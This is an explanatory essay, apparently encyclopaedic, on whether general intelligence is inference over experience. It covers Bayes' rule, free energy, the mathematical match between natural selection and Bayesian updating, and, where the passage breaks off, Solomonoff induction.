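# Can general intelligence be characterised as inference over experience?

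## What does it mean to call intelligence inference over experience?

General intelligence is the ability to become competent in a very wide range of domains, including ones that nothing prepared the learner for. A number of researchers in neuroscience, biology and artificial intelligence hold that this ability is fundamentally one process, inference from experience. On this inference view, the process takes generations in evolution, a lifetime or a training run in learning, and seconds or minutes in thought. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2022) states the view clearly. It defines intelligence as the capacity to gather evidence for a model of the world one senses, and adds that "learning is just slow inference, and model selection is just slow learning", where model selection means replacing one whole model with another.

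"General" is a weaker word than "universal". Universal intelligence would be competence across all computable environments, the standard behind a measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. People fall well short of it. *General intelligence*, an encyclopaedia-style entry on GreaterWrong, a website for AI and rationality, observes that humans learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus, though calculus is objectively the easier task. Yet humans worked out special relativity with no inborn talent for it. The entry also describes a problem that defeats every general reasoner, which is to recover a long random string from its hash, a kind of fingerprint that is easy to calculate and, if the method is secure, infeasible to reverse. Only a program that already has the string stored inside it can output the string at once, and such a program is trivial. Some specialist will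 therefore always beat the generalist at something, which rules out perfect universal intelligence but not general intelligence. The AI researchers Demis Hassabis and Yann LeCun have argued in public over the distinction between the two.

### Inference and Bayes' rule

To infer is to draw conclusions about what one has not observed from what one has. In the ideal form of inference, the reasoner gives each hypothesis a probability and revises it by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in:

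P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

Here h is a hypothesis and d is the data. P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the data. P(d | h) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. P(h | d) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after seeing the data. The divisor P(d) is the probability of the data averaged over all the hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to one.

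Suppose a householder hears scratching in the roof. She thinks it is probably a branch against the tiles (0.5), but it could be mice (0.3) or a squirrel (0.2). She bangs on the ceiling and the noise stops. A branch would stop at that moment only by coincidence, mice might well carry on, and a squirrel would most likely freeze, so she puts the likelihood of the noise stopping at 0.2 for a branch, 0.4 for mice and 0.8 for a squirrel.

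| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Mice | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Squirrel | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | 0.38 | 1.00 |

The squirrel was the least likely cause and is now the most likely, though its probability is still below one half. If the noise starts again and a second bang silences it, the posteriors serve as the new priors. Provided the two trials are independent given the cause, the probabilities become about 0.10, 0.24 and 0.65. However many times she bangs, a loose cable gets zero probability because she never considered it as a possible cause.

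The same figures also give predictions. Before the first bang, the probability that a bang would silence the noise was 0.38, the sum of the fourth column. After it, the probability that the next bang will do so is 0.26 × 0.2 + 0.32 × 0.4 + 0.42 × 0.8, or about 0.52. The prediction is an average of the probabilities that the hypotheses give to the outcome, with each hypothesis weighted by its posterior. Writers on the subject move easily between "inference" and "prediction" because a reasoner with good posteriors over the hidden causes of events can use them to make good forecasts. The converse is less certain, since a rule of thumb may forecast well without representing any causes.

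The sum is easy to compute over three hypotheses but infeasible over all the scenes that could have produced a given photograph. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that this averaging is the main computational burden of the probabilistic approach. Their remedy is variational inference, which replaces the sum with a search for the best approximation to the posterior within a manageable family of distributions. Any real system that infers must use some shortcut of this kind.

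### What counts as experience

"Experience" in the inference view covers all the data that have shaped a system, whether through its ancestors' survival, its own learning or its present input. For a language model, it includes both the training text and the prompt. A trained model can improve at a task from examples in its prompt with no change to its internal settings, which researchers call in-context learning. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) broadens the term, suggesting that a kind of in-context learning occurs wherever earlier parts of a sequence make later parts appreciably easier to predict.

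If everything that shaped a system counts as its experience, then saying that intelligence comes from experience is close to a truism. The substance of the view must therefore be its claim that this shaping is inference, meaning that it at least roughly follows the logic of evidence.

Machine-learning engineers use "inference" to mean running a trained model. They first train the model by adjusting its parameters to fit data, then run it with the parameters fixed. A phone keyboard that suggests the next word is performing inference in this sense whether or not anything in it weighs hypotheses against evidence. The engineers' usage therefore doesn't support the view that intelligence is inference over experience.

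Two families of methods dominate the AI side of the subject: deep learning and search. Deep learning trains networks of many layers of simple numerical units by gradually adjusting the strengths of their connections to reduce the network's errors on a dataset. The textbook *Deep Learning with Python* describes the resulting models as large curves fitted to large datasets, and argues that they adapt poorly to novelty because their parameters are frozen. In-context learning complicates this argument, since a model's behaviour can change in response to its input even when its parameters are fixed. Search generates candidate answers, plans or programs and tests them against a criterion. For example, a chess program may try out sequences of moves and score the positions they lead to.

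### Four strengths of the claim

People who say that intelligence is inference may mean any of four things, and much of the argument about the view arises because people switch between these meanings.

1. Description: it is useful to describe intelligent systems as if they inferred from experience.
2. Ideal: Bayesian inference is the standard that systems approach as they become more intelligent.
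3. Mechanism: intelligent systems actually work this way, with internal states that play the part of probabilities and change roughly as Bayes' rule requires.
4. Whole: there is nothing else to intelligence, so that goals, action and invention are all inference too.

The view's weakness as a description is that it is nearly impossible to refute. Friston and colleagues apply their formalism to everything that persists, and remark that the interior of a rock in a sense "knows" that its surroundings are below the melting point of rock. They grant that a rock is not an agent. But the physics of heat already accounts for everything the rock does, so describing it as inference adds no prediction. A description can be criticised for adding nothing in this way, or for needing a new prior, invented after the fact, to fit each new piece of behaviour.

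The claim about an ideal has more content. *A Unified Theory of Language* (2025) gives the evolutionary argument for it. An animal cannot observe the state of the world directly, so the best action for its fitness depends on how probable the various states are, given what it senses. Bayesian inference supplies those probabilities, so selection should push brains towards it, and the work cites data on perception, foraging and animal learning as consistent with that expectation. The weak point is that computation takes energy and time, which animals have in limited supply. Selection therefore favours the behaviour with the greatest benefit after accounting for the energy and time spent computing it, and that behaviour may come from a simple rule that differs noticeably from Bayesian inference. The claim would be doubtful if systems became steadily more competent without getting closer to the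 ideal, or if their departures from it persisted however much practice and time they had.

Behaviour alone cannot establish the mechanism. *A Unified Theory of Language* moves from data "consistent with" the Bayesian hypothesis to the conclusion that the human brain relies on Bayesian cognition, but a large enough table of stored responses would fit the same data. A better test changes either the priors or the likelihoods and keeps the other fixed. For example, the householder could be told that squirrels have overrun the neighbourhood. If she holds priors and likelihoods separately, her judgement about every kind of noise should shift at once. If she has only memorised what to conclude from each noise, she will have to relearn the cases one by one. Repeated failures to shift at once would count heavily against the mechanism, but not against the ideal.

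Friston and colleagues hold the strongest version of this view. On their account, perception, learning and action all maximise "model evidence", the probability that a model gives to the data (P(d) in Bayes' rule). Perception does so by revising beliefs about the present state of things, learning by revising the model's parameters, and action by bringing about the observations that the model makes probable. They write that nothing else needs optimising. This claim depends on the model encoding preferences as prior beliefs, so that an animal that wants to be warm counts as one that expects to be warm and acts to make the expectation come true. "Prior" then covers both what a system expects and what it wants, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether that is a discovery or a relabelling.

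*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) compares six definitions of intelligence, based on IQ tests, complex problem-solving, reward, adaptation to an environment, learning efficiency and prediction. It judges them by four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: similarity to the everyday concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Prediction does well, but Chen finds that it doesn't explain how predictions connect with behaviour and benefit, and proposes defining intelligence as the ability to predict accurately and to benefit from doing so. This objection is fair, because two equally accurate forecasters do not seem equally intelligent if only one of them ever acts on a forecast. If that difference cannot be restated in terms of priors and evidence, intelligence involves more than inference.

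Bakshi (2026) raises a more sweeping objection in *What General Intelligence Requires*. He lists twenty-three constraints on general intelligence, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics, and argues that none reduces to another. He concludes that no single architectural advance could produce general intelligence. His case for irreducibility rests on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's point that a category in one science can be realised in many different ways at the level below, as money can be coins, shells or bank records. But the conclusion does not follow from irreducibility. Every payment is a physical event even though money cannot be defined in physical terms, and one mechanism could likewise satisfy many constraints that cannot be defined in terms of it. Bakshi's argument therefore gives much less reason to doubt that inference could produce intelligence than to doubt that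 it explains everything about intelligence.

### Prediction from bacteria to chatbots

The fullest recent case for a closely related view is *What Is Intelligence?* (2025) by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who leads a research group at Google on the foundations of AI. The book traces the idea that prediction is the fundamental principle of intelligence to the German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz in the 1860s, and argues that prediction may fully explain both minds and life. Agüera y Arcas defines intelligence as the ability to model, predict and influence one's future. In the *Introduction*, he says that intelligence is the same thing as good prediction and doesn't merely accompany it. He told Big Think that he means it literally when he calls the brain a computer.

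Language models supply the first half of his case. In 2015, Agüera y Arcas's team at Google began working on next-word prediction for a phone keyboard, which looked like a narrow task. But to complete "In stacked pennies, the height of Mount Kilimanjaro is", a predictor needs factual knowledge and arithmetic. To predict what Jen's friends decided to do when she had not left the house since her dog died, it must infer what they thought she was feeling. Any test that can be written in words can be turned into a next-word problem, so next-word prediction includes every task a person can do at a keyboard. Most researchers, including Agüera y Arcas, did not expect better prediction alone to produce such abilities. He changed his mind in 2021 because of LaMDA, a large Google language model that held interesting conversations and passed a range of aptitude tests.

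Almost by definition, a perfect next-word predictor would have to be able to do everything expressible in text. Whether training an imperfect predictor produces general ability is an empirical question. The progress of language models since LaMDA is good evidence that it does, but it does not show that prediction and intelligence are identical, just as the fact that hard training produces strong athletes does not show that strength and training are identical.

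Agüera y Arcas illustrates the other half with a bacterium in the chapter *Survival*. Some bacteria can only swim straight ahead or tumble at random. They drift towards food by tumbling more often when it is growing scarcer and less often when it is growing more plentiful. A bacterium is too small to sense a difference in concentration along its own body, so it has to estimate concentration from the rate at which molecules dock with its receptors. Agüera y Arcas supposes, with invented numbers, that a hundred receptors each register one bit a million times a second. Nearly all of those hundred million bits are useless, and an average rate over each second keeps most of what matters. That average is a latent variable, a quantity that the cell never observes directly but that helps to predict what it will meet next. *Transformers*, another chapter, argues that any sufficiently capable predictor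 that evolves will learn to infer such variables, so what he calls "prediction" involves what the inference view calls "inference".

On this account, an organism's whole competence is one joint probability distribution, P(X, H, O), over external observations X, hidden internal states H such as hunger, and outputs O (actions). Evolution learns the distribution by trial and error, as lineages die out if their models are inaccurate, use too much energy or lead them into danger. Agüera y Arcas derives goals from the same process, without an outside teacher to give rewards. A fit model assigns its highest probabilities to states in which the organism is comfortable, and the organism takes the actions that the model makes probable.

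That step is questionable, because an accurate forecaster in a famine would expect to starve. The fit bacterium's model has to be biased towards comfort, and it has that bias because bacteria with such models left descendants, not because the models were accurate. So P(X, H, O) includes preferences as well as forecasts, much as Friston's priors do. Agüera y Arcas accepts this and therefore rejects David Hume's separation of "is" from "ought", arguing that every model serves some living observer's purposes. A critic can accept the biology and still reply that he has put wanting into the definition of prediction, so it is no surprise that he finds it there later.

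### One mechanism or many

The claim that intelligence is inference is independent of the claim that a single mechanism serves all domains. A brain might consist of separate devices for recognising faces, learning grammar and finding the way home, each with its own hypotheses and priors and none able to take over another's work. If each device updated by Bayes' rule, the inference view would be true of every part of this brain, even though it had no general mechanism. Conversely, a creature might learn everything by one crude procedure, repeating whatever it did just before a reward, without keeping any probabilities. It would have a single mechanism for all domains that was not inference. One could still describe that mechanism as inference, but this would be the weakest of the four claims.

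Finding a brain region specialised for faces would therefore not refute the inference view, and the success of one neural network at law, chemistry and chess does not prove it. General intelligence does not require a single mechanism. GreaterWrong's entry argues that humans outdo chimpanzees at shipbuilding, smithing and swordfighting because these crafts share hidden sub-problems, such as correcting a movement while making it. But it attributes the human advantage to some unknown set of new algorithms, improvements to old ones and brain size.

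Agüera y Arcas answers yes to both questions, and his best example shows why the second needs careful wording. In literate people, a patch of the left temporal lobe turns written words into a form that other brain regions can use. Writing is only a few thousand years old and mass literacy is much younger, so this patch can hardly have evolved for reading. In the chapter *Generality*, he concludes that an ordinary piece of cortex with the right connections learned to read through a generic procedure of predictive learning. If he is right, the procedure is general, much as in the AI writer Jacob Cannell's picture of the brain as a universal learning machine, but the area it produced is specialised for reading. The same difficulty arises in deep learning, where one training method may produce a network that reasons about everything in a single way or one that holds many separate skills.

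## In what sense are evolution, learning and thinking the same process at different speeds?

The claim that evolution, learning and thought are one process at three speeds rests mainly on an algebraic match between natural selection and Bayes' rule. In its simplest mathematical form, selection changes the make-up of a population exactly as Bayes' rule changes a set of probabilities. The match covers only selection, which leaves out much of evolution.

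### Natural selection as Bayes' rule

Take a population of bacteria that reproduce by copying themselves, and sort them into types. Let xᵢ be the share of type i, and let wᵢ be its fitness, the average number of offspring that each member leaves. If there are N bacteria now, the next generation contains N × xᵢ × wᵢ of type i. Its total size is N times the mean fitness w̄, which is the sum of xⱼ × wⱼ over all the types. Dividing the one number by the other gives the type's new share:

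xᵢ′ = xᵢ × wᵢ / w̄

This is the discrete replicator equation. Bayes' rule has the same form, with the prior in place of the old share, the likelihood in place of fitness and the posterior in place of the new share. The divisor P(d) corresponds to mean fitness.

Suppose that there are 1,000 bacteria of three types, whose members leave one, two and four offspring each.

| Type | Share now | Number now | Offspring each | Number next | Share next |
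|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.26 |
| B | 0.3 | 300 | 2 | 600 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.2 | 200 | 4 | 800 | 0.42 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1,000 | | 1,900 | 1.00 |

The new shares equal the probabilities that the householder with the noise in her roof gave to a branch, mice and a squirrel after her first bang on the ceiling. Her likelihoods of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 are in the same ratio as these fitnesses, and only the ratio matters because any common factor cancels. Another generation at the same fitnesses brings the shares to 0.10, 0.24 and 0.65, which match her probabilities after the second bang. Mean fitness corresponds to her forecast that a bang would silence the noise. It rises from 1.9 to 2.58, in the same proportion as her forecast probability rose from 0.38 to 0.52.

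Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, and Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, noticed the identity independently. Shalizi recalls in a blog post, *Bayes < Darwin-Wallace* (2009), that the idea came to him after a seminar on averaging the predictions of many models. Each model's weight fell exponentially with its errors, just as its share would in a very large population evolving without mutation.

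Both men concluded that Bayes' rule is a special case of the replicator equation. In the replicator equation, a type's fitness can depend on the rest of the population. For example, a harmless butterfly that looks like a poisonous one is safer when such mimics are rare, because predators have had less chance to learn that some butterflies with that pattern are harmless. In Bayes' rule, the likelihoods don't depend on how strongly each hypothesis is believed. The probability that a squirrel would freeze at a bang is the same however confident the householder is that there is a squirrel.

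Harper also found a sense in which selection gathers information. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution q is from another distribution p:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

A population's mix of types is evolutionarily stable if selection restores it after a small disturbance. The divergence between the current mix and the stable one is zero when the two are identical. Harper proved that near the stable mix, this divergence falls with every generation. He interprets the remaining divergence as information that the population has yet to gain.

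### How the levels fit inside one another

If evolution, learning and thought each merely resembled Bayes' rule, they would be three examples of one pattern. The inference view makes the stronger claim that each level supplies the starting point for the next. Let m be what an animal inherits, θ what it learns, and s the hidden cause of what it now observes, o. Let D be the data of its lifetime so far. Then:

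- Thought: P(s | o, θ) = P(o | s, θ) × P(s | θ) / P(o | θ)
- Learning: P(θ | D, m) = P(D | θ) × P(θ | m) / P(D | m)
- Evolution: new share of m = old share of m × fitness of m / mean fitness

Evolution sets the learner's prior, P(θ | m). Learning sets the model θ, and thought applies that model to the present case. The householder was born able to tell where a sound comes from, learned over some years how squirrels behave, and needed a few seconds to work out what was in her roof.

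The divisor in the line for learning, P(D | m), connects learning to evolution. It is the probability that the inherited model gives to a lifetime's data, averaged over everything the animal might have learned. The learner needs it only as a divisor, but if an inherited model's fitness is proportional to it, then evolution is Bayesian inference over inherited models, with each lifetime counting as one observation. Statisticians call this comparison of whole models by their average success Bayesian model selection. However, nothing in biology guarantees that the number of offspring is proportional to this probability.

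Language models have a similar nesting.

| Timescale | Animal | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest | Evolution of inherited structure | Design and training |
| Faster | Learning over a lifetime | In-context learning |
| Fastest | Thinking about the present case | Step-by-step reasoning |

Suppose a prompt contains a few receipts in an invented currency and asks how much change a customer should get. The model has already learned arithmetic and the general idea of money in training. From the receipts, it learns that twelve of the small coins make one large one. It then writes out the sum one step at a time, and each written step becomes part of the input for the next. Whether in-context learning follows anything like Bayes' rule is a separate, empirical question.

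The analogy with evolution is most open to dispute in the top row. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026), a textbook on the mathematics of deep learning, likens DNA to a pre-trained large model and describes an "uncanny similarity" between the evolution of early life and that of language models today. But training adjusts a single set of parameters in a direction calculated to reduce error, whereas mutations arise regardless of whether they will help. Training also sets every parameter of a network individually, whereas the human genome contains less than a gigabyte of information, too little to list the strength of every connection in a brain. And a trained model can recall facts that people have to learn after birth, such as the capital of Peru.

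On these grounds training looks more like education than evolution, and evolution is better compared to design, in which engineers vary model architectures and keep the ones that score well. But a model's trained parameters stay fixed while it is in use and are shared by all its conversations, much as inherited structure is shared by a species, which supports the original analogy between training and evolution. There is probably no single right answer, because training combines the roles of evolution and individual learning, which are separate processes in biology.

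Buchanan and colleagues divide natural intelligence into four stages, according to where the knowledge is kept. Phylogenetic intelligence is the knowledge that a species carries in its genes, which life has built up by mutation and selection over about four billion years. Ontogenetic intelligence is what an individual learns, and it became possible when nervous systems appeared some 550 to 600 million years ago. Societal intelligence accumulates in language, with written texts serving a role like that of genes. Scientific intelligence, which began two or three thousand years ago, forms abstract hypotheses and checks them by deduction or experiment. They add that more advanced species depend less on inheritance and more on learning, so their young stay with their parents for longer.

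These stages do not line up with the three speeds. A society's knowledge grows over centuries, more slowly than any individual learns, and quick thought has no stage of its own. Buchanan and colleagues suggest that all four stages share the aim of improving knowledge about the world, but allow that the computations and the physical machinery could differ. They describe only the first three as largely inductive, and say it remains largely unclear how people create advanced mathematical and scientific knowledge. That is a serious exception for a theory of general intelligence, because human generality is most obvious in science.

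A theory can span all these scales without reducing everything to inference. *A Theory of Intelligences* (Hochberg, 2024) covers everything from physical systems to AI, but it requires both "solving", which reduces uncertainty about the current step, and "planning", which breaks a goal into smaller ones.

### Evolution inside a mind

In the nested picture, evolution builds the brain, which does the thinking. In *Evolution in Mind*, Suchow, Bourgin and Griffiths (2017) instead look for evolutionary dynamics within thinking. They reason that if selection is mathematically equivalent to Bayesian updating, a model of an evolving population can also serve as an algorithm for approximate inference. They apply the idea to working memory and creativity.

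Working memory holds a few items in mind for a short time. Suchow and colleagues model it with a particle filter, an algorithm that represents a probability distribution by a limited number of samples, called particles. Each particle is a copy of one hypothesis. When data arrive, the algorithm weights each particle by the likelihood of the data under its hypothesis, then draws a new set of particles from the old one, choosing heavier particles more often. Population geneticists use the same procedure and call it the Wright–Fisher model with selection. In that model, the population stays the same size and each member of a new generation copies a member of the previous one.

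In a typical experiment, people briefly see several objects and then try to remember them. Once the objects disappear, no more data arrive, so all the particles have equal weight and are copied at random. Some objects gain particles and others lose them. Suchow and colleagues add a threshold number of particles below which a memory becomes inaccessible, and with 48 particles they fit the forgetting curves for displays of one to twelve objects. The model can explain why people forget faster when they have more to remember. If two objects share the particles equally, each starts with 24 and chance takes a long time to eliminate either, whereas with twelve objects each starts with four and may soon be lost. Random copying eventually leaves particles for only one object, which fits the finding that memory levels off at one object.

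This is better evidence for random copying than for inference. A Bayesian who receives no new data should not change her probabilities, so the forgetting comes from the random copying, which is not part of Bayes' rule. Suchow and colleagues can answer that a particle filter only approximates Bayes' rule and that the forgetting results from having few particles. The drift would slow down with more particles and vanish with infinitely many.

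The case study on creativity builds on the psychologist Donald Campbell's 1960 theory that creative thought is "blind variation and selective retention", in which people produce ideas more or less at random and keep the useful ones. Suchow and colleagues recast this as the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard statistical sampling method. The algorithm starts from one possible answer, proposes another and compares their scores. In the simplest version, it always moves to a better answer, and moves to a worse one with a probability equal to the worse score divided by the better one. In the long run, it visits each answer in proportion to its score.

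They describe a test of such a model on puzzles that ask for a word linking three others, such as "party" for "surprise", "line" and "birthday". The model wanders through a network of associated words, scoring each word by its average closeness to the three cues. For "falling", "actor" and "dust", it might start at "actor" and pass through neighbouring words before reaching "star". The model tended to solve the puzzles that people solved. Its successive guesses depended on one another, as people's did, and neither the model nor people got steadily closer to the answer.

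But the score in this model measures how useful a word is, not how probable a hypothesis is. Metropolis–Hastings will sample from whatever distribution a programmer supplies, so its success here shows how people search but not that the search is inference. The algorithm also follows one idea at a time, so there is no population to evolve. Suchow and colleagues do not reduce cognition to evolution or the reverse, and they recommend the comparison mainly for processes that psychologists can already explain well as inference.

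### One quantity for every timescale

John O. Campbell, an independent researcher (not the psychologist), draws a bolder conclusion from the algebra in *Universal Darwinism As a Process of Bayesian Inference* (2016). He argues that any process involving a Bayesian update is by definition Bayesian inference. Natural selection involves one, so it is inference, and inference does not need a mind. In his scheme, a genotype is a set of prior beliefs, and the organism that grows from it is an experiment that tests them. He extends the scheme to mental models, cultures and science.

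A device that Francis Galton built for a lecture in 1877 supports Campbell's view. Beads representing the traits of a parent generation fell into a compartment with a curved partition. Those that fell behind the partition represented traits that did not survive, and the rest formed the distribution of the next generation. Statisticians have since used the same device to teach Bayes' theorem.

Campbell's definition is too broad, however. Suppose a saver has £500, £300 and £200 in three investments, and over some years the first keeps its value, the second doubles and the third quadruples. Their shares of her wealth change from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.26, 0.32 and 0.42, but her portfolio has not inferred anything. The biologist Steven Frank, whose mathematics Campbell builds on, accepts that selection and Bayes' theorem have the same form, but objects that the comparison has never helped much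 in understanding selection. Campbell answers that it could become useful as part of a wider theory based on free energy.

Variational free energy is the quantity that Friston's theory puts at the centre of perception, learning and evolution. It depends on an observation o, a model p that assigns probabilities to observations and their hidden causes s, and a current set of beliefs q about those causes. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) gives its two standard forms:

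F = D(q(s) ‖ p(s | o)) − ln p(o)

F = D(q(s) ‖ p(s)) − E[ln p(o | s)]

E is an average over the beliefs q. In the upper form, F is the distance of the beliefs from the true Bayesian posterior, plus the "surprise" of the observation, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. The distance is never negative, so F is never less than the surprise, and the two are equal only when the beliefs match the posterior. The lower form gives the same number but can be calculated without knowing the posterior. It is the "complexity" of the beliefs (how far they have moved from the prior) minus their "accuracy" (how well they explain the observation).

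The householder's figures show the trade-off. After the first bang silences the noise, she could keep her old beliefs, adopt the Bayesian posterior or jump to the conclusion that it must be a squirrel.

| Beliefs after the silence | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.00 | −1.12 | 1.12 |
| Bayesian posterior | 0.16 | −0.81 | 0.97 |
| Certain that it is a squirrel | 1.61 | −0.22 | 1.83 |

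Certainty explains the silence best, but its distance from the prior outweighs that better fit. The posterior has the lowest free energy of any possible beliefs, and that minimum equals the surprise, −ln 0.38.

Perception lowers free energy by changing q, and learning lowers it by changing p. *The hierarchically mechanistic mind* (2019) describes free energy being minimised over five timescales, shaping the brain's momentary state (perception), the body's configuration (action), the connections between neurons (learning and attention), the brain's anatomy (development) and the traits of the species (evolution). *A variational synthesis of evolutionary and developmental dynamics* (2023), by Friston and others, states that "natural selection just is Bayesian model selection". In this account, the slow process constrains the fast one, and both increase the same measure of fitness, the probability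 that a model gives to its data.

The theory makes the nesting precise, but it equates fitness with low surprise, and an animal can have one without the other. A mule on a quiet farm may lead a very predictable life and leave no descendants. A defender could say that the model of a successful species assigns a high probability to reproducing, so a sterile animal's life is very surprising under that model. But the defender would then be choosing the model to make the equation hold. The 2023 paper describes the two processes as "appearing to" optimise one quantity, which is a claim about how they can be described, not about their mechanism.

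### What the equation leaves out

The replicator equation can change the shares of existing types but can never produce a new one, since a type with a share of zero stays at zero. Likewise, plain Bayesian updating cannot raise the householder's belief in the loose cable, which never occurred to her and so starts at zero. Evolution can produce new types through mutation, which plain Bayesian updating lacks. If one per cent of all offspring mutated into a fourth type of bacterium, that type would appear at a share of 0.01 regardless of its fitness. Similarly, the householder would have to move one per cent of her belief to the loose cable without any new evidence.

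*A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (Akyıldız, 2017) shows that selection followed by mutation has exactly the same form as inference in a hidden Markov model. Bayes' rule alone assumes that the truth stays fixed while evidence comes in. In a hidden Markov model, the true state can change between observations, so a good reasoner updates on the evidence, then spreads some probability to the states that the world may have moved to. For example, a householder identifying an animal by its sounds should shift her beliefs a little each morning before she hears anything, because a squirrel might have left overnight and mice might have moved in. *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics* (Pathiraja and Wacker, 2025) makes the connection rigorous for continuous time and continuously varying traits.

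The reply repairs the algebra but raises two problems. For the second step to be good inference, the probabilities of moving from one state to another have to reflect how the world changes, but mutation rates depend largely on errors in copying DNA, and there is no reason to expect the two to agree. The reasoner also needs a list of all the possible states in advance, including those that have never occurred. Akyıldız himself thinks that evolution works more like an algorithm for tracking a moving target than like one for learning, because under mild conditions such a procedure forgets the past exponentially fast.

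Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, gives up the Bayesian comparison altogether because of mutation. He treats every mutation as a small natural experiment, in which the mutant offspring receives the treatment and its parent serves as the control. He proves that the change in mean fitness over a generation has two parts:

Δw̄ = Var(w) / w̄ + E[w × τ] / w̄

Var(w) is the variance in fitness, and τ is the average effect of a type's mutations on the fitness of its offspring, weighted by how often they occur. For the three types of bacteria, the selection term is 1.29 / 1.9, or about 0.68. If one per cent of offspring carried a mutation that halved their fitness, the mutation term would subtract about 0.01. The result has a separate term for mutation, but Iacovacci derives it only for asexual organisms with one set of chromosomes, in an unchanging environment. His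 preferred label has the same problem as Campbell's, because a formula that adds up the effects of mutations does not show that anything has drawn a conclusion from them.

The comparison with inference also leaves out chance. In a finite population some types spread and others vanish by luck, which biologists call genetic drift. The usual reply is that particle filters drift too, so drift is just the error of an approximate method, but in evolution that error can be very large. A classic result in population genetics is that a single new mutant with a one per cent advantage has only about a two per cent chance of establishing itself in a large population. An inference algorithm that discarded 98 out of every 100 slightly better hypotheses would be a poor one. Evolution works despite this only because it has so many individuals and so much time.

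Sexual species also recombine their genes, so offspring inherit a mixture from two parents. Bayes' rule has no matching step, because it doesn't combine parts of different hypotheses. Recombination does resemble another approximation to Bayesian inference. It tends to make the variants of different genes occur independently of one another, and statisticians often simplify a hard problem by treating its variables as independent. But statisticians choose that simplification to stay as close as possible to the true posterior, and recombination is not chosen in this way.

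A different kind of objection is that fitness is not truth, but in special cases fitness does measure accuracy. A desert plant, for example, might make two kinds of seed, one that survives only wet years and one that survives only dry years. A lineage that makes a fraction q of wet-year seeds grows in proportion to q in a wet year and to 1 − q in a dry year. After seven wet years and three dry ones, its size is proportional to q⁷ × (1 − q)³. A forecaster who put the chance of a wet year at q would have given that exact sequence of years the same probability, q⁷ × (1 − q)³. A lineage with q = 0.7 is then 2.3 times as large as one with q = 0.5, and 4.6 times as large as one with q = 0.9. Selection here favours the best forecaster, so it matches Bayes' rule in substance as well as in form.

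In general, though, selection acts on beliefs only through the actions they lead to. Fudenberg and Lanzani, in *Which misspecifications persist?*, analyse a population in which each generation learns from the previous one's data, and models of the world spread if they lead to better actions. They find that a mutant whose model fits the data better can still fail to spread, because the model leads it to an action with a lower payoff. Similarly, a mouse that runs only from dangers it considers likely may live longer if it greatly overestimates how often a rustle is an owl. Evolution can therefore settle on a false prior and keep it. This doesn't show that accuracy is useless, because a mouse with accurate beliefs that also weighed the cost of being eaten would do just as well.

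Even if the equations matched perfectly, the processes might not share a mechanism. The replicator equation describes anything that grows in proportion to its current size and at its own rate, which is why it fits the saver's investments. Economists and physicists have also derived it from simple trial-and-error learning, as *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) recounts, so Shalizi likens Bayesian updating to habit formation as well as to evolution. *Bio-inspired feedback-circuit implementation of discrete, free energy optimizing, winner-take-all computations* (2016) shows that the same update formula describes inference if its inputs are log-likelihoods and choice between actions if its inputs are gains in utility. We therefore cannot tell from the formula alone whether a system is working out what is true or what is worth doing.

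In *Multilevel selection as Bayesian inference, major transitions in individuality as structure learning*, Czégel, Zachar and Szathmáry (2019) consider whether the match between selection and Bayesian inference is an accident of two very simple formulas. They extend it to populations with several levels, such as genes within cells within organisms, and show that selection at all the levels together corresponds to inference in a hierarchical Bayesian model. The joining of single cells into a new kind of organism corresponds to adding a variable to the model, and a higher average fitness corresponds to better evidence for the larger model. The match therefore holds beyond the simplest case, but the extension still takes fitness to be likelihood at every level, so any problem with that assumption applies to it too.

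The most direct reply would be to find a real evolutionary process in the brain. Researchers in Darwinian neurodynamics, the subject of *Novelty and imitation within the brain* (2021), are exploring how groups of neurons might copy activity patterns from one another, with variation and selection among the copies. If brains do this, evolution and thought would share a mechanism as well as an equation. The finding would not extend to current deep learning, because ordinary training improves a single set of parameters rather than selecting from a population.

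## Is there an ideal method of inference that works in every domain?

The householder could never suspect a loose cable, because she gave that explanation no probability at the start. In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a reasoner that considers every explanation a computer program could express. His method, Solomonoff induction, averages the predictions of all the programs that could have produced the data, giving more weight to shorter ones. It is the leading candidate for an ideal method of inference and has very strong guarantees. But no computer can carry it out, and every method that a computer can carry out fails on some pattern that a computer could produce.

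### A weighted average over all programs

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, starts with the task of predicting a sequence of zeros and ones, one bit at a time. Any computer file is such a sequence, so the task covers weather records, photographs and books. A predictor is a rule that takes the bits so far and gives a probability for the next one.

Take a list of hypotheses μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on, each of which gives a probability μᵢ(x) to every string of bits x. Give each hypothesis a weight w(i), its prior, so that the weights add up to no more than one. The mixture of the hypotheses is

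ξ(x) = Σ w(i) × μᵢ(x)

To predict the next bit, we condition the mixture on the string x observed so far. The probability that the next bit is 1 is ξ(x1) / ξ(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. The householder did the same calculation when she predicted whether a second bang would silence the noise.

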